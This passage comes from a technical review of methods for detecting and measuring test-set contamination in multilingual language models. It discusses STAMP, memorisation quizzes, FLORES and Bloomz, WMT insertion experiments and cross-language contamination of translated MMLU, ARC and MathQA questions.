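Random guessing among five options gives 20%, but this is only a rough baseline. Taking the best result from several positions raises the expected score. If a model guessed at random on 100 questions in each of four positions, its best result would average about 24%. Putting the originals only in positions that the model tends to avoid lowers the expected score.

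The quiz also assumes that only memory can distinguish the original from the decoys. If the synonyms sound forced, a model may choose the original because it reads better.

### The 2026 results

Uppadhyay and colleagues applied STAMP and the quiz to seven models: Aya Expanse 8B and 32B, Tiny Aya, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 4B. They ran STAMP separately on each model-language pair and flagged pairs with p below 0.05. The quiz figures below are maximum recognition rates, averaged over models and languages. AfriMGSM extends MGSM to African languages, Global MMLU and MMMLU are translations of MMLU, and IndicParam and MILU test knowledge in Indian languages.

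| Benchmark | Model–language pairs flagged by STAMP | Share flagged | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 19 of 28 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 35 of 77 | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | 26 of 124 | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam | 3 of 69 | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| MMMLU | 2 of 98 | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU | 5 of 292 | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| FLORES | 15 of 1,252 | 1.2% | not tested |
| INCLUDE | 3 of 308 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
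| MILU | 0 of 77 | 0.0% | 21.7% |

A properly calibrated test with a cutoff of 0.05 flags about 5% of clean cases, so the rates of 0% to 4.3% for FLORES and the newer sets are not evidence of contamination. Differences within that range, such as 1.0% for INCLUDE and 4.3% for IndicParam, don't show that one set is cleaner than another. Likewise, most of the quiz averages are near or below the 20% expected from guessing. PAWS-X and MGSM stand out on both STAMP and the quiz, while AfriMGSM stands out only on STAMP.

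The paper concludes that older and better-known datasets are more contaminated. This is plausible, since older files have had more time to spread online, but FLORES is older than MGSM and has one of the lowest contamination rates.

A low rate of flagged pairs doesn't show that a benchmark is clean either. STAMP flagged 15 of the 1,252 FLORES pairs. A test with a 5% false positive rate should have flagged about 63, even if no model had trained on FLORES. The pairs aren't independent, because every language has the same sentences, but the rate was below 5% for each of the seven models. This suggests that the test, as used here, is too conservative.

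Release dates offer another check. IndicParam came out in November 2025, after all of the models except Tiny Aya, so the other six can't have trained on the published dataset, although some of its questions may have been online earlier. STAMP flagged three of those six models' 57 pairs (5.3%), about as many as expected by chance. Llama 3.1 came out before MILU, INCLUDE and Global MMLU, and STAMP flagged it in none of their 97 language versions.

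The quiz does worse on this check. Gemma 3 12B chose the original for 36.0% of the IndicParam items, although the model was released eight months before the dataset. Its rate on PAWS-X was only slightly higher, at 41.3%. Unless the IndicParam questions were already circulating in the same wording, something other than memory helped the model choose the originals. A rate well above 20% is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless the tester also knows the same model's rate on unseen items in that language.

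### Human originals and machine paraphrases

STAMP's assumptions don't hold for these benchmarks. STAMP uses one process to generate several watermarked versions of a benchmark, then chooses at random which one to make public. PAWS-X and MGSM published their items years ago without this step, so Uppadhyay and colleagues compared each original with nine paraphrases by Qwen 3.5, a large multilingual model. People had written or translated most of the originals, so the originals and the paraphrases came from different processes.

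The STAMP paper warns against this comparison, citing research showing that language models tend to favour machine-written text over human text, whether or not they trained on it. To show that the two kinds of text differ, Rastogi and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words. It could tell human originals from machine rewordings with an AUROC above 80% on four of five datasets, but couldn't distinguish between rewordings with different watermarks.

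STAMP flags a benchmark only when the original is easier for the model to predict than its paraphrases. If machine-written text is generally easier to predict, the original may not meet that condition even if the model trained on it. This would explain why STAMP flagged so few FLORES pairs.

The bias can also go the other way. Watermarking makes text slightly harder to predict, and so does clumsy paraphrasing, which is more likely in languages that Qwen handles poorly. A model that never trained on the original could then still predict it better than the paraphrases, which would look like contamination.

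PAWS-X may have an additional problem. The two sentences in each example often contain nearly the same words in a different order, so the first makes the second easy to predict. If the paraphrasing model rewords each sentence differently, the second becomes harder to predict, which would give the original pair an advantage unrelated to training. The paper didn't measure this effect, which wouldn't apply to MGSM.

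The high rates for PAWS-X and MGSM are still the best evidence of contamination here. They are far above 5%, the quiz also suggests contamination, and any general preference for machine-written text would have lowered them. But a p-value from this version of STAMP no longer has its usual meaning, so 67.9% isn't an estimate of the share of model–language pairs that are contaminated. Testing models older than PAWS-X and MGSM would give a better idea of how often the method gives false positives.

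### Why the FLORES results disagree

In 2024, the order test flagged FLORES for all seven models, while in 2026 STAMP flagged it in 1.2% of cases. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was in both studies, the order test flagged FLORES, but STAMP flagged only three of 204 languages.

Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest that the earlier method measured "surface-form overlap" and STAMP measured memorisation. But the earlier FLORES results came from the order test, which doesn't search for overlapping text. Like STAMP, it checks the model's behaviour for traces of training.

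A more likely explanation is that the order of FLORES isn't arbitrary. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* reports that the benchmark usually includes three to five consecutive sentences from each article, and the published files keep them together. Suppose a sentence about a storm reaching the coast is followed by "It then turned north." Any competent model will assign the second sentence a higher probability there than after a sentence about museum tickets. Shuffling separates the two, so even a model that never trained on FLORES will assign a higher probability to the published order. In English, the model may also have learned the sequence from the original Wikimedia article.

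Ahuja and colleagues' sampling could have made this worse. They spread 5,000 items evenly over each benchmark's languages and divided them into 48 shards. With about 200 languages, each language would have roughly 25 sentences and each shard 104, so a shard would cover about four languages. If the items were listed language by language, shuffling a shard would also have mixed its languages, and text that keeps switching languages is harder to predict.

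The seven flags are therefore poor evidence that these models trained on FLORES. STAMP's comparison with machine paraphrases may hide contamination, so its low rate is equally poor evidence that the models are uncontaminated. Running both tests on a model known to have trained on FLORES, such as Bloomz, would show which of them can detect contamination.

### Weaker tests in smaller languages

STAMP and the quiz both depend on another language model to write the paraphrases or decoys, so they work less well in languages that model handles poorly. Uppadhyay and colleagues measured how much GPT-4.1's decoys differed from the originals. The difference was smallest in the Amharic part of AfriMGSM, at 5.8%, and largest in the English part of Global MMLU, at 48.1%. In eight of the 85 dataset–language combinations it was below 10%, which makes the options so similar that a model would score near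 chance even if it had trained on the items. Decoys that contain misspellings or change the meaning have the opposite effect, making the original easy to spot even for a model that never trained on it.

This makes it hard to interpret the gap between English and other languages in the quiz results.

| Benchmark | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 47.6% | 30.1% |
| AfriMGSM | 45.7% | 15.3% |
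| MGSM | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| MILU | 37.9% | 18.6% |
| Global MMLU | 26.1% | 16.6% |

Models may have trained on more English test items, which are copied more often. But decoys that are too close to the original would also lower the rates in low-resource languages, even if exposure were the same in every language. The 15.3% average for AfriMGSM outside English therefore does not show that its African-language versions are clean.

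The name of the dataset also affects the recognition rate. MGSM and AfriMGSM contain the same English maths questions, so the team gave the models 100 identical items under both names. The recognition rate changed by 1 percentage point for Aya Expanse 8B and by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B, with an average change of 9.7 points. The averages over all models were still close, at 44.0% and 45.7%, because the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Differences of ten points between models or benchmarks may therefore be unrelated to which items a model trained on.

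Even a well-calibrated test may miss items that a model trained on in another language. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) tried several detectors, including the order test, on this kind of contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can also weaken the signals these tests rely on.

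## Experiments that train models on translation test sets

Tests on released models can at best show that a model was trained on a benchmark. To measure how much such training raises scores, researchers deliberately train a model on test items and compare it with one trained without them. Translation suits these experiments because each item has a source sentence and a reference translation, and researchers can include either or both in the training data.

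### BLEU and COMET

To calculate BLEU, let *p*ₙ be the share of a translation's *n*-word runs that the reference contains, for each length *n* from one to four. The score is

100 × *B* × ⁴√(*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄),

where *B* is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case *B* is smaller and lowers the score. The software normally adds up the counts for the whole test set first, but a single sentence shows how strict the measure is. Suppose the reference is "The hens lay eggs every day of the year" and a model writes "each day" instead of "every day". The four shares are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, and BLEU is about 60. One harmless synonym has cost 40 points.

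Two good translators rarely choose the same words throughout, so even an excellent translation usually scores far below 100. A model that averages 80 or 90 on a whole test set is reproducing most references almost word for word, most likely because it has memorised them.

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It compares a translation with both the source and the reference, and gives a score that usually lies between 0 and 1. It depends more on meaning than on exact wording, so using "each day" where the reference has a different phrase with the same meaning would lower the score very little. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use COMET and BLEU together. They take a BLEU of 80 with a COMET of 0.9 as a sign of contamination, and a BLEU of 40 with the same COMET as a sign of a good translator. An ordinary BLEU score doesn't rule out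 contamination, since a model that has memorised only a few references can still have one.

### Adding test items during pretraining

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 325 billion tokens each. The training text was 60% English, 35% text in eight other languages, and 5% sentence pairs for translation. The main test set came from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation contest.

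They first searched the training text for the test items. They counted an item as present if a single match covered more than 70% of its source or its reference. About 10% of the items met this condition, mostly for only the source or only the reference, and the team removed them from the tests. The share was 6.7% for WMT 2023 (681 of 10,172 items) but 29.6% for a smaller set from FLORES (900 of 3,036). The FLORES items paired sentences in three low-resource languages with English ones. The team had deliberately left those three languages out of the training text, so most of these matches were probably English sentences that had been on the web before the benchmark existed. Some of the WMT matches were stock phrases, such as "For more information see our Privacy Policy."

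The team then trained a clean baseline model of each size. Every contaminated model started from a copy of the baseline saved partway through training and continued on the same text, with test items replacing a small part of it. This more than halved the computation needed. It also removed some chance differences, because each contaminated model and its baseline had the same starting values and nearly the same data.

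The contaminated models differed in three respects:

- **Content.** The team inserted only the source sentences, only the references, or both together in the format of the test ("German: … English: …").
- **Timing.** The items went in after 30%, 60% or 90% of training, or at random points between 30% and 90%.
- **Copies.** Each item appeared 1, 10 or 100 times.

### One side or both

Inserting both sides of the test items raised BLEU by up to 30 points in the larger model and by about 9 in the smaller one. The average gain was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. The table shows the average change in BLEU over ten WMT 2023 language pairs when the items were inserted after 90% of training, calculated from the scores that Kocyigit and colleagues report.

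| Model and inserted text | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, source only | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 8 billion, reference only | −0.1 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| 8 billion, both | +2.3 | +8.7 | +16.0 |
| 1 billion, both | +1.1 | +3.7 | +5.8 |

Training on the source sentences alone had no useful effect, and the references alone had only a small one. The paper concludes that extra copies make little difference when only one side is present, although in this setting the average for references rises slightly as copies are added.

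Inspections of FLORES left open how much a model gains if its corpus contains the web pages that the English sentences came from, and these results help answer that. Across the four directions into English, 100 copies of the English reference alone, added late in training, raised scores by 0.9 points on average. Copies of the source pages alone are therefore unlikely to explain a large advantage, at least in models of this size.

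Test sets on the web don't usually come in the format of a translation prompt. *FLORES-200* (2022), the download page for that benchmark, describes a separate file for each language, with the sentences in the same order. To imitate this, the team inserted one copy of each source and each reference late in training, as separate examples. This raised scores more than the reference alone did, but less than the paired format did. The effect was larger when both sides were in the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update. A model can apparently make some use of the two sides even if nothing marks them as translations of each other.

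Scores also improved on MetricX, which measures meaning. Like COMET, it is a neural network, but lower scores are better. For English to German, adding 100 copies of both the source and reference text late in training improved the larger model's score from 3.64 to 2.21. This is not evidence of better translation, because a model that reproduces a correct reference also gets the meaning right.

### Separating inflation from learning

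Professional translations are good training material, so a model that trains on a test set may also become a better translator. To separate this from memorisation, Kocyigit and colleagues looked at the WMT 2024 test set, which they hadn't inserted. If the model has really improved, its score should rise there too. The inflation is then

(gain on WMT 2023) − (gain on WMT 2024).

Adding 100 copies of the 2023 English-to-German test set, with both source texts and translations, late in training raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score on that test from 30.95 to 47.55, a gain of 16.60 points. Its score on the clean 2024 test rose from 24.01 to 26.14, a gain of 2.13. The inflation is the difference between these gains, 14.47 points, so most of the improvement doesn't carry over to new text.

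The table gives the same calculation for four language pairs.

| Language pair | Copies | Gain on 2023 test | Gain on 2024 test | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 1 | 3.39 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| English–Russian | 1 | 1.55 | 2.20 | −0.65 |
| English–Ukrainian | 1 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1 | 2.28 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| English–German | 100 | 16.60 | 2.13 | 14.47 |
| English–Russian | 100 | 12.19 | 3.65 | 8.54 |
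| English–Ukrainian | 100 | 18.34 | 2.93 | 15.41 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 100 | 16.95 | 2.18 | 14.77 |

When the training data contains a single copy of the test set, about two thirds of the average gain also appears on the clean 2024 test, and for English to Russian the clean test gains more. Without the 2024 results, a reader would have attributed the whole rise of two or three points to memorisation. With 100 copies, the gain on the contaminated test is nearly seven times as large as with a single copy, while the gain on the clean test is only about one point larger.

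The subtraction assumes that real learning raises both scores equally, which is only roughly true because the two tests contain different texts. The paper also warns that a BLEU point doesn't mean the same thing at every level of the scale. Each figure comes from one training run, and the team noticed that scores for individual language pairs varied between checkpoints. These problems could explain a difference of half a point, but not one of 14 points.

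When the team inserted only one side, the gains on the two tests were about the same. When it inserted both sides, the average gain was up to 26 points higher on the contaminated test than on the clean one.

### Timing, copies and model size

The effect of test items inserted all at once fades as training continues. In one German to English example, with 100 copies of both the source text and its translation, early insertion briefly raised the larger model's score to about 70. After roughly 100,000 more training steps, the score had dropped to about 40, compared with 33.6 for the baseline. Late insertion produced a smaller jump but a higher final score of 47.6. The paper suggests that early insertion has the stronger immediate effect because the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is higher then.

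Spreading the copies over training raised final scores the most. This is also the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their data and copies of a test item are likely to be on unrelated pages. Kocyigit and colleagues argue that experiments that add test items only at the end of training may exaggerate the effect of contamination. That is true compared with adding the items early, but such experiments would understate the effect compared with spreading copies throughout training.

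More copies of both sides raised the average score at either model size, but not the score for every language pair. For some pairs, the gain peaked at 10 copies and then shrank, which the paper says earlier work had also found.

The difference between the two model sizes is harder to interpret. Both models trained on 325 billion tokens, about 41 per parameter for the larger model and 325 for the smaller one. Chinchilla scaling, a widely used rule of thumb, recommends about 20. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that models with up to 1.6 billion parameters could forget even test items repeated 144 times if the training data exceeded five times the Chinchilla amount. Kocyigit's smaller model trained on about 16 times the Chinchilla amount and the larger one on about twice. Part of the larger model's greater gain may therefore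 come from having less other text per parameter, not from its size itself. Kocyigit and colleagues kept the amount of data equal to isolate the effect of size, and acknowledge that it was probably too much for the smaller model.

Bordt's result also suggests that a heavily trained modern model may retain little from a test file that it processed only once, early in training. It is weaker evidence that models forget pages that recur throughout the corpus or data used in the final stages of training.

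### Languages almost absent from training

The FLORES items were sentences in Yoruba, Wolof and Acehnese (in Arabic script) with English translations. These languages were deliberately left out of the training text, so the models could hardly translate them. The table gives the larger model's final scores when trained with and without both sides of the test items.

| Copies | Acehnese–English | Yoruba–English | Wolof–English |
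|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 1.78 |

Even 100 copies had no measurable effect. Immediately after insertion, scores rose by three points at most. The references were in English, which made up most of the training text, so the model should have been able to memorise them about as well as other English sentences. A plausible explanation is that it couldn't tell the Yoruba sources apart well enough to connect each one with its reference.

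Low-resource languages may still be vulnerable to contamination. Once a model knows some of a language, contamination seems to inflate its scores more if it started out weaker. Scores rose more for translation out of English than into English, although the models were better at English than at the other languages. With 100 late copies, the larger model gained an average of 16.9 points in the five directions out of English and 14.5 in the four directions into it. Swahili has a moderate amount of text on the web, so it could be a language that models know well enough to be affected but are still weak at. The experiment didn't include it.

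### A model that trained on FLORES

Tan and colleagues instead studied a released model that is known to have trained on a test set. The model, Bloomz, is multilingual and comes from BigScience, an open research project. Its developers included FLORES-200 in its fine-tuning data as translation exercises, as described in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2022). During fine-tuning, the model learned to predict only the reference translation, not the prompt containing the source sentence.

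The data contained each reference translation many times. BigScience's *Dataset Card for xP3* lists 265,071 examples for Twi, which it describes as single-sentence translations from FLORES. FLORES has 2,009 public sentences, so each must occur about 130 times on average, with different source languages or instructions. Bloomz may have trained on fewer copies, because its fine-tuning covered 13 billion tokens and not necessarily all of xP3.

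Tan and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter Bloomz on 997 FLORES sentences in every direction between 15 languages. They used Llama 3.1 8B as a control, because its developers report no use of FLORES. Contamination tests on Llama have given conflicting results, but its scores in this experiment looked ordinary, with a BLEU of 30 to 40 in only a few directions.

Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 when translating into English, French, Malayalam, Odia, Portuguese, Tamil, Vietnamese and Chinese. To check whether it was simply very good at some of these languages, the team also tested it on sentences from PMIndia, which comes from the website of India's prime minister, and from *Mann ki Baat*, the prime minister's radio talks.

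| Direction | FLORES | PMIndia | *Mann ki Baat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Malayalam | 75.44 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| English–Odia | 69.21 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| English–Tamil | 87.55 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

Differences in subject matter can easily change a BLEU score by ten points, but not by 70 or 80, so Bloomz was reproducing FLORES reference translations it had memorized.

The scores depended far more on the target language than on the source. Scores into Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu were close to zero from every source language, but translating from these three gave medium scores into several of the targets that Bloomz had memorised. The fine-tuning collection has about 265,000 examples in each of the three, so a shortage of copies can't explain the low scores. However, they are among the smallest languages in the collection, which BigScience designed to match the mix of languages in pretraining. The model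 had probably learned too little of them to memorise or produce the references. Kocyigit and colleagues similarly found that contamination has an effect only if the model has learned some of the language.

### Changing the source sentence

Tan and colleagues next asked whether Bloomz needed the exact source sentence to recall a reference. They had Llama translate the Portuguese, Assamese or Bambara version of each sentence into another language, such as Vietnamese, and then had Bloomz translate the result into Tamil. Llama's Vietnamese sentence was supposed to have the same meaning as the one in FLORES, but its wording was different.

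Where Llama translated well, Bloomz still scored above 60. With the rougher translations from Assamese, it scored 45 to 50 for the five large languages tested. Translations from Bambara were mostly nonsense, and recall almost disappeared. But some sources with almost no wording in common with the original, including Malayalam and Odia ones, still led to scores between 20 and 60.

Similar wording didn't reliably predict recall either. Llama's paraphrases of the Vietnamese sentences had a BLEU of 62.6 against the originals, and Bloomz scored 62.2 when translating them. The versions translated from Portuguese had a BLEU of only 30.8 against the originals, but Bloomz scored 79.4 on them. The researchers noticed that even poor back-translations often kept names and numbers, and suspected that these triggered the recall.

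To test this, Tan and colleagues replaced names, dates and similar details in about 640 sentences and scored the output against the original references. Replacing one detail per sentence lowered Bloomz's BLEU by 5 to 10 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 10 to 20. They conclude that the drop is a useful sign of memorisation.

This conclusion is doubtful, because the references still contained the old details. If the source now mentions an Argentine footballer and the reference a Brazilian one, a correct translation will lose points, while a model that reproduces the reference from memory will lose none. Llama, the control, also lost about 5 points with one replacement and about 10 with all of them. Bloomz's scores after the change are more informative than the size of the drop, since a close match with an outdated reference suggests that the model is still reproducing it from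 memory.

*CULTIVAR* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury et al., 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, fixed this by changing the references too. GPT-5.5 rewrote 200 FLORES sentences for each of 27 combinations of language and place. For example, a German sentence about the United States might become one about Switzerland with the same structure. People who knew the language and the place checked the results. The team then compared how well 32 models translated the old and new versions into English.

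For most models, BLEU rose or fell by no more than about two points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.4 points, which supports its use as a control. The exceptions were Aya Expanse 8B, which lost 8.9 points, and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a translation model, which lost 9.7.

There was no direct evidence that these two models reproduced the old references from memory. Words removed in the rewriting appeared in their output at rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, close to the average of 0.9% for all models. The two models may instead have adapted to the style and sentence patterns of FLORES. A manual check of Chinese translations fits this explanation. Seed-X made 61 errors and Qwen3.5 9B made 54, yet Seed-X's BLEU was between 4.6 and 9.2 points higher. Chen and colleagues didn't include Bloomz, so it isn't known how large a drop the method would show for a model that certainly memorised the test.

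### From trained directions to untrained ones

In a multiway parallel test set, the same Tamil sentence is the reference for translation from English, French, Swahili and every other language. A model that trained on the English–Tamil items might therefore gain an advantage in French–Tamil too. Tan and colleagues call this cross-direction contamination. The effect can't be isolated in Bloomz because its fine-tuning data covered many directions.

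They therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on FLORES sentences in English and ten other languages, using only translation directions to and from English. They then tested all 110 directions between the 11 languages, 90 of which the model hadn't trained on.

BLEU rose in most of the untrained directions, by up to 16 points. The main exceptions were directions into Vietnamese and Swahili, where it fell for most source languages. Among the trained directions, those into English gained more than those out of English. One likely reason is that the English references were repeated more often. If every pair was used in both directions, each English reference was the target 30 times, for ten source languages in each of three passes through the data, while each Tamil reference was the target only three times.

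BLEU rose, but COMET fell in every translation direction except those into Maori and Xhosa, where the model had been so poor that the team thinks it could hardly get worse. The team suggests that the model memorised some references completely and got worse at the other sentences. For example, suppose a model starts with a BLEU of 20 and a COMET of 0.85. After fine-tuning, it reproduces a tenth of the references exactly and translates the rest slightly worse than before, at 18 and 0.80. If the memorised sentences score 100 and 0.95, the averages are about 26 and 0.82, so a developer who reported only BLEU would report an improvement.

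The team didn't test the fine-tuned model on another test set, so the results don't show how much the BLEU gains are inflated. Some of the gains could come from the model learning the style of FLORES. The drop in COMET makes it unlikely that the model got better at translation in general.

### Why references alone did so little

The two studies seem to disagree about the target side because they use it to describe different things. Kocyigit and colleagues varied which text went into the pretraining data and found that inserting references alone had little effect. Tan and colleagues were describing the model's output when they attributed Bloomz's high scores to memorised references.

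To recite a reference translation in a test, a model must have memorised it and must recall it when given the source sentence. A model trained on references without their source sentences may memorise them, but it doesn't learn to link them to the sources. If "Hens lay eggs every day" is somewhere in the corpus, the model may be able to finish the sentence after "Hens lay", but it has not learned to produce it in response to "Kuku hutaga mayai kila siku". Bloomz, by contrast, learned each reference as the answer to a source sentence, in many languages. This also explains how the effect can spread to new translation directions. A Swahili sentence that the model understands, or that merely contains the right name and date, may be enough to make it recall a Tamil reference that it learned as the translation of an English sentence.

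Other results fit this account. Separate copies of the source and reference had an intermediate effect, which makes sense if the model could connect some of them by itself. The Yoruba items failed despite being paired, probably because the model was too weak in the source language to use the source as a prompt. Bloomz fits this account less well, because it scored above 10 from Ewe and Maori into a few targets despite having no intentional training in either language. Names and numbers in the source may have been enough of a prompt, and Bloomz was also trained on the references far more intensively than the models in the Yoruba experiment.

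That difference in intensity could also explain the whole contrast. Bloomz was trained on up to about 130 examples per reference, in a final stage made up largely of exercises in the test's format. Kocyigit and colleagues used at most 100 copies, mixed into ordinary text. Nobody has fine-tuned a model on FLORES references alone at Bloomz's intensity, or tested the models from the pretraining study in translation directions whose pairs weren't in their training data. Either experiment would help show how much of the effect comes from pairing and how much from repetition.

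## Experiments that train models on translated test questions

A model that trains on multiple-choice questions with an answer key can learn to link each question to its correct answer. To measure how much this helps when the training and test questions are in different languages, researchers have trained models on translated test sets and scored them on the English originals.

### Three English tests in seven languages

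Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated cross-language contamination in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They experimented on two multilingual models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, using the test sets of MMLU, ARC-Challenge (ARC's harder school science questions) and MathQA (maths word problems). They had LLaMA3-8B translate the questions into seven languages. They then trained each contaminated model on one test set in one language, with 36 passes through the data, to predict every token of the questions, options and answers.

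The table shows accuracy on the English tests. The headings after "Clean" give the language of the training questions.

| Model and test | Clean | English | Spanish | French | Italian | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 65.3 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| LLaMA3, ARC | 60.8 | 91.6 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 66.3 | 46.2 |
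| LLaMA3, MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen1.5, MMLU | 60.1 | 97.9 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 73.2 | 67.9 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen1.5, ARC | 64.2 | 97.0 | 63.7 | 69.4 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 84.0 | 62.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen1.5, MathQA | 39.0 | 95.6 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 77.2 |

The MMLU gains in the paper's table range from 1.4 to 17.4 points, although its text describes a consistent improvement of 5–10%. Training LLaMA3 on the English questions added 34.2 points and training it on the Spanish ones added 16.8, so about half of the effect carried over between languages, compared with only 4% for German.

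On MathQA, at least two thirds of the effect carried over from every language. Numbers stay the same in translation, so a model may recognise a maths problem by its numbers and recall the answer without relying much on the words. Names and numbers seem to have helped Bloomz recall translations in the same way.

The ARC results are erratic. Seven of the 14 models trained on translations scored lower than the clean model. Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translations are the cause, and training for 36 passes on a small, badly translated text could also damage a model. European languages generally transferred better to English than Asian languages did, but Qwen's best ARC result came from training on Chinese.

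The experiment has no control model trained for the same length of time on other translated questions, so training on exam questions in general could explain a gain of one or two points on MMLU. It is very unlikely to explain a rise from 42% to 95% on MathQA.

### Detectors that missed the translations

Yao and colleagues then tried three existing detectors on the contaminated models, always with the English questions. None of them worked for translations.

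The order test flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, the LLaMA3 model trained on German MMLU (p = 0.003). With a cutoff of 0.05, the test would flag about two of 42 clean models by chance. It also missed four of the six models trained on the English questions, perhaps because those models had not learned the questions in their published order.

Guided prompting, which asks a model to fill in a hidden answer option, failed to detect contamination even in English. The clean LLaMA3 got 8.2% of the hidden MMLU options right, compared with 4.8% for the version trained on the English test.

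The third detector gives the model the beginning of a question and its options, and checks whether it continues with the exact wording. This worked for models trained on the English questions, which continued correctly in 33% to 73% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% for clean models. But 41 of the 42 models trained on translations scored lower than their clean counterparts. They had learned the wording of the Spanish or Korean version, which would not help them reproduce the English.

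### Replacing the wrong options

Yao and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on wording. It replaces the wrong options of each question with correct answers to other questions, then shuffles the options. The options for the hen question might become "1945", "hen", "photosynthesis" and "Paris". The new version is easier for a model that understands the question, because most of the wrong options make no sense. A model that has only memorised which answers are correct should have trouble choosing, since it has learned all four as correct answers.

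The table shows how many points each model gained or lost on the altered test compared with the original.

| Model and test | Clean | Trained on English | Trained on translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, MMLU | +26.3 | −17.0 | −42.7 to −9.1 |
| LLaMA3, ARC | +12.7 | −59.9 | −53.5 to +13.8 |
| LLaMA3, MathQA | +13.6 | +0.3 | +1.0 to +5.9 |
| Qwen1.5, MMLU | +17.5 | −17.3 | −7.5 to +4.4 |
| Qwen1.5, ARC | +21.8 | −67.4 | −49.5 to −26.1 |
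| Qwen1.5, MathQA | +5.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +4.6 |

Every model trained on translations gained less than its clean counterpart, except LLaMA3 trained on the German ARC questions, which gained slightly more. That training had raised its original score by only 0.3 points, so there was little inflation to detect.

The large drops may simply come from memorised answer letters, rather than from confusion between correct answers. In MMLU and ARC, the model answers with a letter. If it has memorised that the answer to the hen question is C, shuffling the options is enough to make it fail. Nine of the 14 models trained on ARC translations scored between 24.9% and 26.9% on the altered test, which is what a model that recalled only the old letters would get. In MathQA, the prompt contains only the question, and the scoring software compares the probabilities of the answers themselves. Contaminated models'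 scores fell little, if at all, on this test. Yao and colleagues attribute this to numbers being hard to memorise without the question. Shuffling the original options without replacing any would help show whether memorised letters or confusion caused the drops.

Small gains are also hard to interpret when the original score is high. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most five percentage points, however well it understands the questions.

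These problems matter more for released models, where the tester has no clean copy for comparison. Yao and colleagues tested 12 such models and considered four results suspicious:

- **Phi-2 on MMLU.** Its score rose only from 23.8% to 25.0%. Both figures are at chance level, so the model was apparently unable to answer the questions in this format. That would prevent a gain whether or not it had trained on them.
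- **Phi-2 on ARC.** The gain was 4.4 points, from 42.9%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.
- **GLM4 on ARC.** The gain was 5.5 points, but the model started at 86.4% and could have gained no more than 13.6.
- **Abel-7B on MathQA.** This model, which specialises in maths, gained 1.4 points. The other 11 gained between 4.7 and 13.0.

The results for Abel-7B and for Phi-2 on ARC are worth following up, but a small gain could also come from a model's difficulty with the prompt.

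### Arabic questions in increasing amounts

*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) fine-tuned four models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions in Arabic. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the English MMLU.

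| Model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |

All four scores rose with each increase in Arabic questions. Gemma stayed close to the 25% chance level throughout, so it had learned little that it could use in English.

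The models that trained on more Arabic questions also trained for longer, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. This seems to have affected Llama's score, which rose by 4.9 points when 10% of the questions were added to its training data. If the model had learned the answers to all of those questions and nothing else, its score would have risen by only about 6.7 points, a tenth of the 66.8% it had been getting wrong. It could have gained nearly three quarters of that from learned answers alone, but some of the gain more likely came from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. The paper doesn't report separate scores for questions that were and weren't in the training data, which would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

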